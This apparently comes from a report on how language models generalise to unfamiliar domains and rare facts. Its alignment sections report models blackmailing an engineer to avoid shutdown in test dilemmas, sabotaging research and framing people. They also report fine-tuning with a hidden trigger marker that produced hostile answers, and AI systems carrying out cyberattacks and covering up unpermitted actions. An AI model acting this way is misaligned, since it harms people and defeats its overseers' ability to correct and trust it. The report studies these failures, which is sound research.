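- When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the program did about as well in Indiana as on new X-rays from the original two.
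- When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the program did better than the balanced version on new X-rays from the original two, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana.

The size of the original fall is less certain. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval for the AUC there is wide, from 0.745 to 0.885. People labelled the Indiana X-rays by hand, while software labelled almost all the others from written reports, which may account for some of the fall. Performance fell significantly in three of the five comparisons between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals. Programs trained at Mount Sinai alone or NIH alone did about as well in Indiana as on new X-rays from their own hospital.

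Developers can sometimes remove a shortcut once they know about it. Janizek and Erion (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, trained a program that detects pneumonia to ignore whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. Patients too ill to stand are usually X-rayed from front to back, so the direction is a clue to how sick someone is. The program then did better at hospitals outside its training data. A language model that reads medical notes might pick up similar clues from a ward's template or abbreviations, and developers would have to notice those clues before they could train it to ignore them.

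### When accuracy in old and new domains rises together

Despite these failures, a score in one domain is often quite a good guide to performance in another. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, mostly to classify images, and plotted each model's accuracy on new kinds of data against its accuracy on familiar data. They used a scale that stretches out the differences near 0% and 100%. In many cases, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line.

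The table shows R², the share of the variation in new-domain accuracy that a fitted line accounts for. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

| Change from old data to new | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs, collected again in much the same way (CIFAR-10) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| A larger set of photographs, collected again (ImageNet) | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from later years | 162 | 0.984 |
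| Wildlife photographs from new cameras, models pretrained on other images | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Models usually lost accuracy on the new data, but the line relating old scores to new ones predicted how much. Suppose two models score 80% and 90% in an old domain and 60% and 75% in a new one. If the pattern holds, a third model that scores 85% in the old domain should score about 67% in the new one. Drawing the line requires testing several models on examples from the new domain whose correct answers are known. Without those tests, a user can reasonably hope only that the better model in the old domain will also be better in the new one.

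The pattern did not hold when Miller and colleagues trained models to find breast cancer in small patches of tissue from several hospitals and tested them on patches from another hospital. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Models that were 95% accurate on tissue from the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, to 95% on tissue from the new one. Averaging over ten training runs of each model did not remove the spread. Randomly altering the training images to make them more varied reduced it considerably. Pretraining on ordinary photographs did not make the results at the new hospital easier to predict.

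Adding random noise to images also weakened the pattern, but adding artificial fog did not. To explain the difference, Miller and colleagues built a simple mathematical model in which the result depends partly on how a change affects the data's covariance, meaning how different features vary together. The model explains only part of the difference, and a hospital can't use it to tell in advance whether its own data will follow the line.

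The straight lines of Miller and colleagues are compatible with the scattered results of D'Amour and colleagues because the two groups compared different ranges of models. Miller and colleagues included very weak and very strong models, and across such a wide range, a model that is much better in one domain is usually better in another. The 100 BERT models were all within one percentage point of each other on the ordinary test, so their scores there were little help in ranking them elsewhere. Benchmark scores are similarly little help to a buyer choosing between leading language models that score nearly the same.

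### Whether anything is new to a model trained on almost everything

Most of these image models learned from a single collection of pictures, while a current language model learns from trillions of tokens on nearly every subject. The claim that no domain is really new to a language model is therefore partly true. Questions from a lawyer and a heart specialist can both resemble text in the training data, which helps explain why one model can do well in both fields.

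The right answer to a familiar question can change, as it may when WHO publishes its new COPD guidelines. A subject such as microlithiasis can also appear too rarely in the training data for the model to learn it well.

Broad training doesn't remove underspecification either. D'Amour and colleagues took an image model that Google had pretrained on a very large collection of pictures and trained 30 copies of it on a standard task. The standard deviation of the copies' accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 points on photographs with severely altered contrast. Language models can also fail on familiar tasks, as GPT-5 sometimes did when Dong and colleagues changed small details of simple requests.

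Training after pretraining is also much narrower than pretraining. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that came from this difference. In 2025, Anthropic tested AI models in fictional dilemmas where they worked as agents, able to act through software tools such as email. Some, including Claude, blackmailed an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. Nearly all of the training meant to make Claude 4 behave well had consisted of chats without tools.

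The researchers concluded that Claude had fallen back on patterns from pretraining and continued the scenario as a dramatic story, probably influenced by science fiction about dangerous AI. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The training data included plenty of text about AI systems in such situations, but much of it described the wrong behaviour. Although the subject was familiar from pretraining, working as an agent was a new domain for Claude's training in good behaviour.

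### Whether good conduct carries over

The blackmail cases concern a model's conduct, which includes whether it tells the user the answer honestly, follows instructions and stays within its permissions. This is different from its competence, or ability to find the right answer. A model could know a great deal about lung disease and still hide a mistake in a patient's record. Someone who relies on a model in a new setting needs both its competence and its good conduct to carry over.

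Training a model on bad behavior in one narrow domain can make it behave badly in unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them to the user. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

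Whether the trained model gave hostile answers depended on the context of the training examples. When the user in the examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class, the model did not give hostile answers. In another version, the examples contained flawed code only when the request included a particular marker, and the trained model gave hostile answers only when the marker was present. A tester who didn't know about the marker would have found little wrong with that model.

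Kutasov and colleagues studied the opposite problem of how to make good conduct spread. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then compared several kinds of extra training.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in dilemmas like those in the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
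| The same kind of dilemmas, with more discussion of ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasons | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| An AI advises people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice examples were chats in which a person asked for help with an ethical problem, quite unlike the test, in which Claude itself had to decide what to do. They still worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

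The model trained on advice also did best in a broader automated check of its conduct. Training on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in the broader check. Anthropic had used such dilemmas to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released to the public. That model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. This kind of training has an effect similar to contamination, because the test score no longer reveals problems elsewhere.

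Other training material that looked nothing like the test also helped. The researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which AI systems behaved well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later training. Adding descriptions of software tools to ordinary chat exercises also reduced the model's misbehaviour when it acted as an agent, even though it never needed the tools in those exercises.

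These results show that good conduct can carry over to quite different situations, but the experiments used mainly Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and the company designed both the training and the tests. Kutasov and colleagues say that they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover, and that they don't fully understand why some of the methods work.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with a similar approach. It tested midtraining, an extra stage between pretraining and the later training that shapes a model's answers. Training on documents about badly behaved AI made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model had learned to reason through problems. In more realistic chats and agent tasks, a model trained on documents about well-behaved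 AI scored about the same as one trained on documents about badly behaved AI. OpenAI calls these early results and remains hopeful about other kinds of midtraining. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so it is unclear which of these explains the different results.

Earlier training can also affect what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that discussed a written description of how a model should behave. Two models trained on documents about different descriptions ended up with different values after identical training in good conduct. This resembles underspecification, since one set of good examples can be consistent with more than one set of values and so can't alone determine which values a model will apply in a new situation.

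The most encouraging results come from problems researchers already know how to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad conduct, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But the agents had scores to improve because all ten problems already had public benchmarks. In a new field, researchers may not yet know which kinds of bad conduct to measure.

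Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was still cautious in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports failures outside fictional dilemmas, in which Claude and other AI systems carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

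## How accuracy falls when training data are scarce

A model can also fail in a subject because its training data cover it too rarely. Researchers have measured how accuracy falls as a subject becomes rarer, first for facts and later for tasks, and have tested how well larger models and retrieval compensate.

### Why rare facts are hard to store

In any large collection of text, a few subjects are very common and most are very rare. Their frequencies roughly follow a power law, in which the frequency of the *k*th most common subject is proportional to 1/*k*^*a*, where *a* is a constant. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) puts *a* at about 1.23, based on 65,026 concepts in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly work. At that value, the tenth most common subject appears about 1/17 as often as the first, and the thousandth about 1/4,900 as often.

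Training on a fact changes a model's parameters in proportion to how often the fact appears, so the model learns rare facts weakly. Those facts also share the model's limited capacity with everything else it learns. Smith and colleagues cite an estimate that a model can hold about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. By that estimate, a model with eight billion parameters could hold about two gigabytes of facts, a tiny fraction of the size of its training text.

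A model represents each concept as a direction in a space with many dimensions. In a space with *N* dimensions, at most *N* directions can be at right angles to one another, and a model learns far more concepts than that. It therefore stores them in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. When the model retrieves one fact, it also weakly activates others. The typical overlap between two random directions is about 1/√*N*, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000.

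On this account, a model recalls a fact if the fact's signal is stronger than the interference. More training examples strengthen the signal, and more parameters reduce the interference. Smith and colleagues' results fit this explanation but don't rule out others. Badhe and colleagues describe theoretical work in which interference affects the rarest concepts most, because they end up in the directions that overlap most.

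According to Badhe and colleagues, a model may recall a weakly stored fact only when the question closely resembles the text in which the fact appeared. For example, a model might name SLC34A2, the gene mutated in microlithiasis, when a question is worded like a journal abstract, but not when a patient's mother asks in her own words.

### Counting the documents behind an answer

The best-known evidence comes from models whose training text anyone can search. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted the training documents relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They found these mentions with software that recognises the names of people, places and things, which took about three weeks to process 2.1 terabytes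 of text.

The counts of relevant documents are rough. The researchers read one document for each of 300 questions, and 33% contained enough information to answer the question, while another 27% contained something relevant. Even so, accuracy closely tracked the counts. The largest version of BLOOM, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

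Both names had to appear in the same document. Among questions where fewer than five documents contained both, accuracy was unrelated to the number of documents that mentioned only one. A model could therefore be trained on many papers about microlithiasis and still not learn which gene causes it, if few of those papers name the gene.

Kandpal and colleagues found that people who answered a similar set of questions with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. This is evidence that questions about rare facts aren't simply harder.

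The researchers also tested whether relevant documents cause higher accuracy by training a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice. Before the second run, they chose 100 questions from each level of frequency and deleted every document relevant to them, about 30% of the training text. The second version did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but the two versions differed little on questions that had few, because the first had done badly on those too. The experiment shows that relevant documents improve accuracy, but it doesn't show how much each extra one adds.

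On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of model size. Kandpal and colleagues extended that line and estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people, though their introduction gives 10¹⁵ as an example, a thousand times fewer. The higher figure is nearly six million times the size of the largest BLOOM model, so the estimate is better read as a sign of how slowly accuracy improves with size than as a forecast. It also depends on training methods staying the same, but Zhang and colleagues found that near-best scores on a test of broad knowledge rose over time among models of the same size.

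### Rare tasks and improbable answers

Scarcity also affects tasks that don't require remembering a fact. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 simple puzzles with one right answer. In one, the model had to decode a message by moving each letter a fixed number of places back in the alphabet. Moving letters 12 places is no harder than moving them 13, but ciphers with a shift of 13 are over 100 times more common on the internet.

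GPT-4 correctly decoded one message encoded with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." Given the same message with a shift of 12, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer is a good English sentence, and nothing in it suggests an error.

GPT-4 also did better when the correct answer was an ordinary sentence than when it was an unlikely string of words, even though the procedure was the same.

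| GPT-4's task | What varied | More common or probable | Less common or probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating into Pig Latin | The variant of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Decoding a cipher | The correct answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | The correct answer | 97% | 53% |
| Writing in a cipher | The original sentence | 21% | 11% |

The following year, the group repeated some of these tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason through a problem before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), they found that the model was nearly as accurate on rare tasks as on common ones. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time.

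The gap returned on harder tasks. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 was clearly better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order. Its accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to use more tokens to reach improbable answers, so the extra reasoning made up for only part of the difficulty. Both models are now old, and their scores don't show how well current models would do.

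These results matter in unfamiliar fields, where the right answer is often one that training makes the model unlikely to give. For example, a patient may have microlithiasis, a rare disease, when the X-ray is also consistent with tuberculosis.

Models can also be less accurate when the language of a question is rare in their training data. Badhe and colleagues cite research in which models often failed reasoning problems written in African American Vernacular English but reliably solved the same kind of problem in standardised English. Models also did worse on messages in Indian languages when people typed them in Latin letters, even when the models seemed to understand what the sender wanted.

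### A formula for factual recall

Kandpal and colleagues looked at model size and frequency separately, while Smith and colleagues combined them in one formula. Smith's team asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from energy, with 8.6 million works in OpenAlex, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. The models produced about 8,900 references.

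A program called SourceVerify compared each reference's title, authors, year, journal and identifier with online catalogues. A matching detail raised the score and a contradicted one lowered it. The researchers multiplied this score by another for relevance to the topic, which gave each reference a quality between 0 and 1. The formula predicts a model's average quality on a topic:

quality = σ(α log *P* + β log *S* + γ)

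*P* is the number of parameters, and *S* is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex. The logarithms are base 10. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. The fitted values are α = 1.48, β = 0.46 and γ = −5.19, which make sense only if *P* is counted in billions.

Take a model with 40 billion parameters and the topic of insecticide-treated bed nets for malaria, which has 1,331 works:

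- For this model and topic, *z* = 1.48 × 1.60 + 0.46 × 3.12 − 5.19 = −1.38, and the predicted quality is 0.20.
- Malaria prevention has about ten times as many works (13,463). This adds 0.46 to *z*, and the same model's predicted quality is 0.29.
- A model with 400 billion parameters adds 1.48 to *z* instead, and its predicted quality on bed nets is 0.52.

Making a model ten times larger therefore helps much more than having ten times as many works on a topic. Matching that gain would take about 1,600 times as many works, because 1.48/0.46 is 3.2 and 10^3.2 is about 1,600. But topics differ far more in number of works than models do in size. Energy has about 270,000 times as many works as school dropout prevention in rural areas, while the largest model used to fit the formula has 405 times as many parameters as the smallest.

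The formula traces an S-shaped curve, so the same change in model size or documentation matters most in the middle and least at the ends. At the top, accuracy has little room to improve. At the bottom, models fill in a template instead of recalling real papers. Eight of the nine political science references from the very small Llama 3.2 1B were the same 1971 book with different years, and Qwen3 8B gave an author called Smith in all 24 topics.

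#### How far the formula can be trusted

Smith and colleagues fitted the formula to 16 models from four families, all of them dense, meaning that they use all their parameters for every token. The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in quality across models and topics (*R*² = 0.599). Size alone accounts for 42%, and the number of works adds 18 percentage points. Of all 38 models, 37 did better on better-documented topics, with a median correlation of 0.55.

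The other 40% includes differences in how developers train their models. Llama 3.1 8B had an average quality of 0.32 and Qwen3 8B had 0.05, although both have eight billion parameters and answered the same requests. A user who knows only the topic and a model's size could therefore be badly wrong about the model's quality. The formula also doesn't predict which of ten references will be false.

*S* is also only a proxy for the amount of training text on a subject. Smith and colleagues could not see any model's training text, and a subject with many papers in OpenAlex might have few in a particular collection. Broad topics may also be easier because they have more right answers. A model asked for ten works on energy can name any of 8.6 million, while a model asked about rural school dropout has only a few dozen suitable works to recall. This difference may account for some of the effect of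 *S*.

The real papers that models recalled are a better test of whether frequency matters. If models learn often-mentioned papers first, small models should recall mainly famous ones. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B.

The study is observational, so it can't prove that frequency caused the differences. It covered only references, only in English, and used one wording of the request. Matthew Smith, who led the study, co-founded SourceVerify, but the other four researchers checked the program without using his ratings. The program agreed with human reviewers 94.4% of the time and never accepted an invented reference as real.

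### Facts that must be seen and facts that can be derived

A scholarly reference is an arbitrary fact, because nobody can work out who wrote a paper, or when, from general principles. The name of the gene behind microlithiasis is arbitrary in the same way, so a model can supply it only if it was in its training data or is given with the question.

A model can derive other facts from general rules. A child develops microlithiasis only after inheriting a faulty copy of the gene from each parent, so if each parent carries one faulty copy, each child has a one-in-four chance of the disease. A model that has learned the general rules of inheritance can calculate this even if no training document states it for microlithiasis. In practice, questions often combine arbitrary and derivable facts, and a model can reason correctly from an arbitrary fact that it has recalled incorrectly.

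#### Programming in rare languages

Programming can test derivation, because the same problem can be set in a common language or a rare one. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) set 80 standard problems in five languages that people invented mostly as jokes or puzzles. On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, 684,596 projects were labelled as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare, a language in which programs look like plays.

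The best models solved all 80 problems in Python, but the best score in the rare languages was 11%, even though the models received full documentation with every problem. Three worked examples raised the average by only 0.8 percentage points. Scarcity isn't the only cause of the fall, because these languages are also difficult by design. Brainfuck, for example, has just eight commands, and people struggle with it too.

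Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six models on the same problems in four of the languages. This time the models worked as agents that could edit files, run their programs any number of times and submit up to three answers. The table compares their results with their scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in well-known Python projects.

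| Model | Familiar Python projects | Four rare languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | 78.2% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 11.3% |

On the familiar Python benchmark, all six models scored within seven percentage points of one another. In the rare languages, the best and worst models were 88 points apart. Kimi K2.5 came last there although its Python score was close to GPT-5.4's, so a buyer could not have predicted the gap from the Python scores alone.

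The strongest agents often wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck code instead of writing it directly, then ran the result and corrected the Python. On one problem, Opus 4.6 wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand, which failed, and then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes, which passed every test. When Sharma and colleagues banned this method, the number of Brainfuck problems solved fell from 64 to 27 for Opus 4.6 and from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4.

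These agents succeeded by turning a rare task into a common one, which they could do because running a program immediately shows whether it works. Few unfamiliar fields offer such a check. A doctor can't test a diagnosis of microlithiasis a hundred times to see whether it is wrong.

#### A counterexample nobody had seen

In July 2026, a model helped to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. No training document could have contained the disproof. Stephen Smale put the conjecture on a 1998 list of 18 major problems for the next century, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. It concerns rules that turn one set of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much such a rule stretches or shrinks the space around each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere,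 the rule can be reversed within a small enough region around any point. The conjecture was that the whole rule can then be reversed.

A spiral staircase seen from above shows how the first condition can hold without the second. Neighbouring steps don't overlap, so the view from above shows which step a climber is on if we already know roughly how high they are. Without knowing the height, we can't identify the step, because steps on different floors lie over the same spot.

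Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on 20 July. The mathematician Terence Tao writes out the map in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new. The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it turns three inputs, (0, 0, −¼), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), into the same output, (−¼, 0, 0), so the input can't be identified from the output alone.

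Anyone can check the counterexample with a short calculation, but finding it was hard. The rule has degree seven, and a general polynomial of that degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust, while 1,329 coefficients must be zero for the determinant to be constant. Tao judged that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find such a rule. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the counterexample with proof-checking software in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They note that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work leading to the rule.

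A model can therefore succeed without a precedent. The training text contained no counterexample, but it contained a lot of algebra from which to build one. The case is weak evidence of how often such attempts succeed, because failures rarely make the news.

However well a model reasons, it can't deduce arbitrary facts, such as the news of a discovery announced after its training ended. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), a blogger describes asking Claude, within days of the counterexample's discovery, what mathematicians had believed beforehand. Claude answered that no one had found a counterexample and that the problem was still open.

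### What each remedy repairs

Larger models recall more facts, but recalling the rarest ones takes the largest models. In Smith and colleagues' test, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. They estimate that raising the dropout score to 0.90 would take about 50 trillion parameters. The rounded values in their paper give about 33 trillion instead, so an estimate this far beyond the data is very sensitive to small changes in the formula.

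Collecting more text of the same kind helps little, because facts that are rare in one collection tend to be rare in others. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five collections, which different groups had put together. The correlations between the rankings were between 0.87 and 0.97. The researchers also expected only small gains from collecting five times as much text.

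Text on other subjects can help a model learn more from a few examples. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tested small language models on pairs of sentences such as "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sleeping on the mat". A model passes if it gives the sensible sentence a higher probability. The models did worse on rarer words. But when a word appeared equally often in two training sets, models trained on the set of 100 million words generally handled it better than models trained on the set of 10 million.

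Retrieval is the best-supported way to improve accuracy on arbitrary facts that someone has written down. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia passage containing the answer, accuracy rose sharply, and the models now did best on the rarest facts, as people had. That test assumed a perfect search, but an ordinary search program that supplied three paragraphs also improved accuracy, however common or rare the fact was. The improvement was especially large for rare facts, although the program was slightly worse at finding the right passage for those.

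Retrieval can also make answers worse. Badhe and colleagues report that this often happens when the model could already recall the fact, and that models have trouble when the retrieved documents contradict each other. Some systems therefore search only when a question seems to concern something rare, which requires them to identify such questions.

A model that has the right document may still lack the skill to use it. In tests by Algayres and colleagues, a simple form of retrieval helped nearly all the models with the meanings of rare words but not with their grammar. The models in *EsoLang-Bench* had the complete manual for each language and still failed almost every problem.

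Sharma and colleagues tried two ways of teaching other models the strongest agents' method for solving problems in Brainfuck. With written advice, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved 12 of 80 problems, and GPT-5.4 mini improved only from 5 to 8. When the researchers added a small library of working Python code that contained no solutions to the test problems, Sonnet 4.6 solved 64 and GPT-5.4 mini solved 53. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 7 even with the library. For a skill that is rare in training data, working code may help more than written advice, provided the model is strong enough to use it.

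**Fine-tuning and editing.** Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, can give rare material more weight. The evidence here is more limited, and most of it comes from studies that Badhe and colleagues summarise. In those studies, giving rare examples more weight worked in controlled settings but risked making the model forget common material. Developers can also correct an outdated statement by changing the parameters that store that single fact, but a long series of such edits damages related facts and eventually the whole model.

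Developers can have a strong model write extra examples on a rare subject, known as synthetic data, to make that subject more frequent in the training text. This suits skills that need practice and facts that are known but rarely repeated. It can't supply facts that the writing model doesn't have, and it makes any errors in the examples more frequent in the training text too. Badhe and colleagues warn that if models train repeatedly on text from other models, rare material gradually disappears from what they produce.

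Repeating rare examples during training can also compromise privacy. According to Badhe and colleagues, rare examples are the ones models are most likely to leak word for word, and repetition makes leaks more likely. If a hospital fine-tuned a model on its two or three microlithiasis records, the model might answer questions about the disease better, but it could also reproduce part of a patient's notes for a stranger.

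## Why models guess when they do not know

A model that has learned too little about microlithiasis could abstain by saying that it doesn't know the answer. Models often hallucinate instead, stating a plausible falsehood with confidence. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three were wrong. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek suggested "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The researchers attribute such answers partly to pretraining, which makes false statements about rare facts hard to avoid, and partly to the way developers score models, which discourages abstention.

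### How much is missing from the training text

Good–Turing estimation uses the observations in a sample to estimate how likely the next one is to be something new. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose a collection of text contains 20 statements of people's birthdays:

- seven about Albert Einstein
- four about Marie Curie
- three about Charles Darwin
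- one each about six other people.

Six of the 20 statements, or 30%, are about someone whose birthday appears exactly once. An estimated 30% of further birthday statements from the same sources would therefore be about someone whose birthday is not in the collection.

We can see why by removing one of the 20 statements at random and treating it as the next to arrive. That person's birthday is missing from the other 19 only if it appeared once, and the chance of picking such a statement is 6 in 20. An estimate from 20 statements is rough, but it gets more precise as the collection grows.

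Collecting more text doesn't always reduce the share of facts that appear only once. Kalai and Vempala (2024) note in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that this share often stays about the same when frequencies follow a power law, because a larger collection also brings in new rare facts.

### From missing facts to false statements

Suppose pretraining on the 20 statements works well, so that the model writes about each person's birthday as often as the original sources do. About 30% of its birthday statements will be about people whose birthdays it has never seen. It has no way to work out those dates, so its guesses will be correct about once in 365 tries. Nearly 30% of all its birthday statements will therefore be false, even though every statement in its training text was true.

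The model could avoid these errors by writing only about the nine people whose birthdays it has seen. But then all of its birthday statements would be about those nine, who account for only about 70% of the birthday statements in the sources. Pretraining penalises this, because the loss is very high whenever the next passage is about someone to whom the model assigned almost no probability.

Kalai and Vempala turn this into a theorem about calibrated models. Calibration here concerns how often a model generates a statement, not how confident it says it is. Among statements that the model generates with a given probability, the average frequency in the original sources should equal that probability. For *n* training documents, the theorem guarantees with at least 99% probability that

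hallucination rate ≥ once-seen share − miscalibration − 300*F*/*H* − 7/√*n*

*F* is the number of true statements of the relevant kind, and *H* is the number of plausible false ones. The researchers give the example of posts about who ate what for lunch, where, when and why. False combinations of these details vastly outnumber true ones, so 300*F*/*H* is tiny. If half of such posts appear only once in a very large collection, a calibrated model should make up about half of the lunches it describes.

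This version of the theorem is much weaker for birthdays. There are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so 300*F*/*H* is 0.82, and the guaranteed rate cannot exceed 18%.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Each training document contains at most one fact, and the documents are independent samples from a world that doesn't change.
- The training text contains no errors.
- There are many more plausible falsehoods than truths.
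- The facts are arbitrary, so the training text gives no reason to think that one unseen statement is more likely to be true than another.
- The model writes freely, without a question to answer.

The argument assumes that training text contains no errors and that users ask only about things the text covers. In practice neither is true, which would probably make hallucinations more common. The assumption that facts are arbitrary matters more, because a model that can infer an unseen fact from a pattern may get it right.

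### Telling valid answers from errors

Kalai and colleagues extend the argument to models that answer questions and may abstain. They compare generating an answer with the apparently easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid.

Imagine a pile of responses. Half are valid ones, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors chosen at random. Let *V* be the number of possible valid responses and *E* the number of possible errors. Any language model can sort the pile if we accept a response when the model gives it a probability above 1/*E* and reject it otherwise. The theorem links the model's mistakes in this sorting task to the errors it makes when it writes:

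error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − *V*/*E* − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model writes responses above the cut-off and how often the training distribution contains them. The proof has three steps:

1. Consider the errors that the model wrongly accepts. Each makes up 1/(2*E*) of the pile, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/*E*. The model therefore writes these errors at least twice as often as they occur in the pile.
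2. Consider the valid responses that the model wrongly rejects. Their share of the training distribution is twice their share of the pile. Apart from the gap δ, the model writes responses below the cut-off equally often.
3. At most *V* of the responses below the cut-off are valid, and the model writes each with a probability of at most 1/*E*. Valid responses therefore account for at most *V*/*E* of what it writes there, and the rest are errors.

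Suppose a model sorts 10% of the pile wrongly, *V*/*E* is 0.5% and δ is 1%. It must then make errors in at least 20% − 0.5% − 1% = 18.5% of what it writes.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model gave too little total probability to the responses above the cut-off, raising all their probabilities slightly, by the same factor, would reduce the loss. Pretraining should make this correction if the model is flexible enough.

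When questions are included, the bound depends on how many valid and wrong answers each question has. A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. If 20% of the birthday examples in training are about people who appear only once, and there are a billion examples, a perfectly calibrated model must be wrong at least 19% of the time. With a million examples, this minimum falls to about 8%, because the bound makes a larger allowance for chance.

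Adding "I don't know" to some of the training examples doesn't remove this floor on the error rate. The researchers also prove that, in their simplified setting, some calibrated model has an error rate close to the share of facts seen only once in training, so the floor can't be much higher than that.

### What the bound does not show

The theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* applies to models that imitate their training text well. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it doesn't imitate that text and so is badly calibrated in this sense. Training after pretraining can push a model in that direction. Kalai and Vempala say explicitly that their result doesn't make hallucination inevitable, although the title is easy to misread that way.

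The theorem applies to a detail that appears in a single case report, such as the age at which one patient first had symptoms. It does not apply to facts that a model can derive or that appear many times in the training data. The gene behind microlithiasis, SLC34A2, appears in many papers, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a model to get it wrong.

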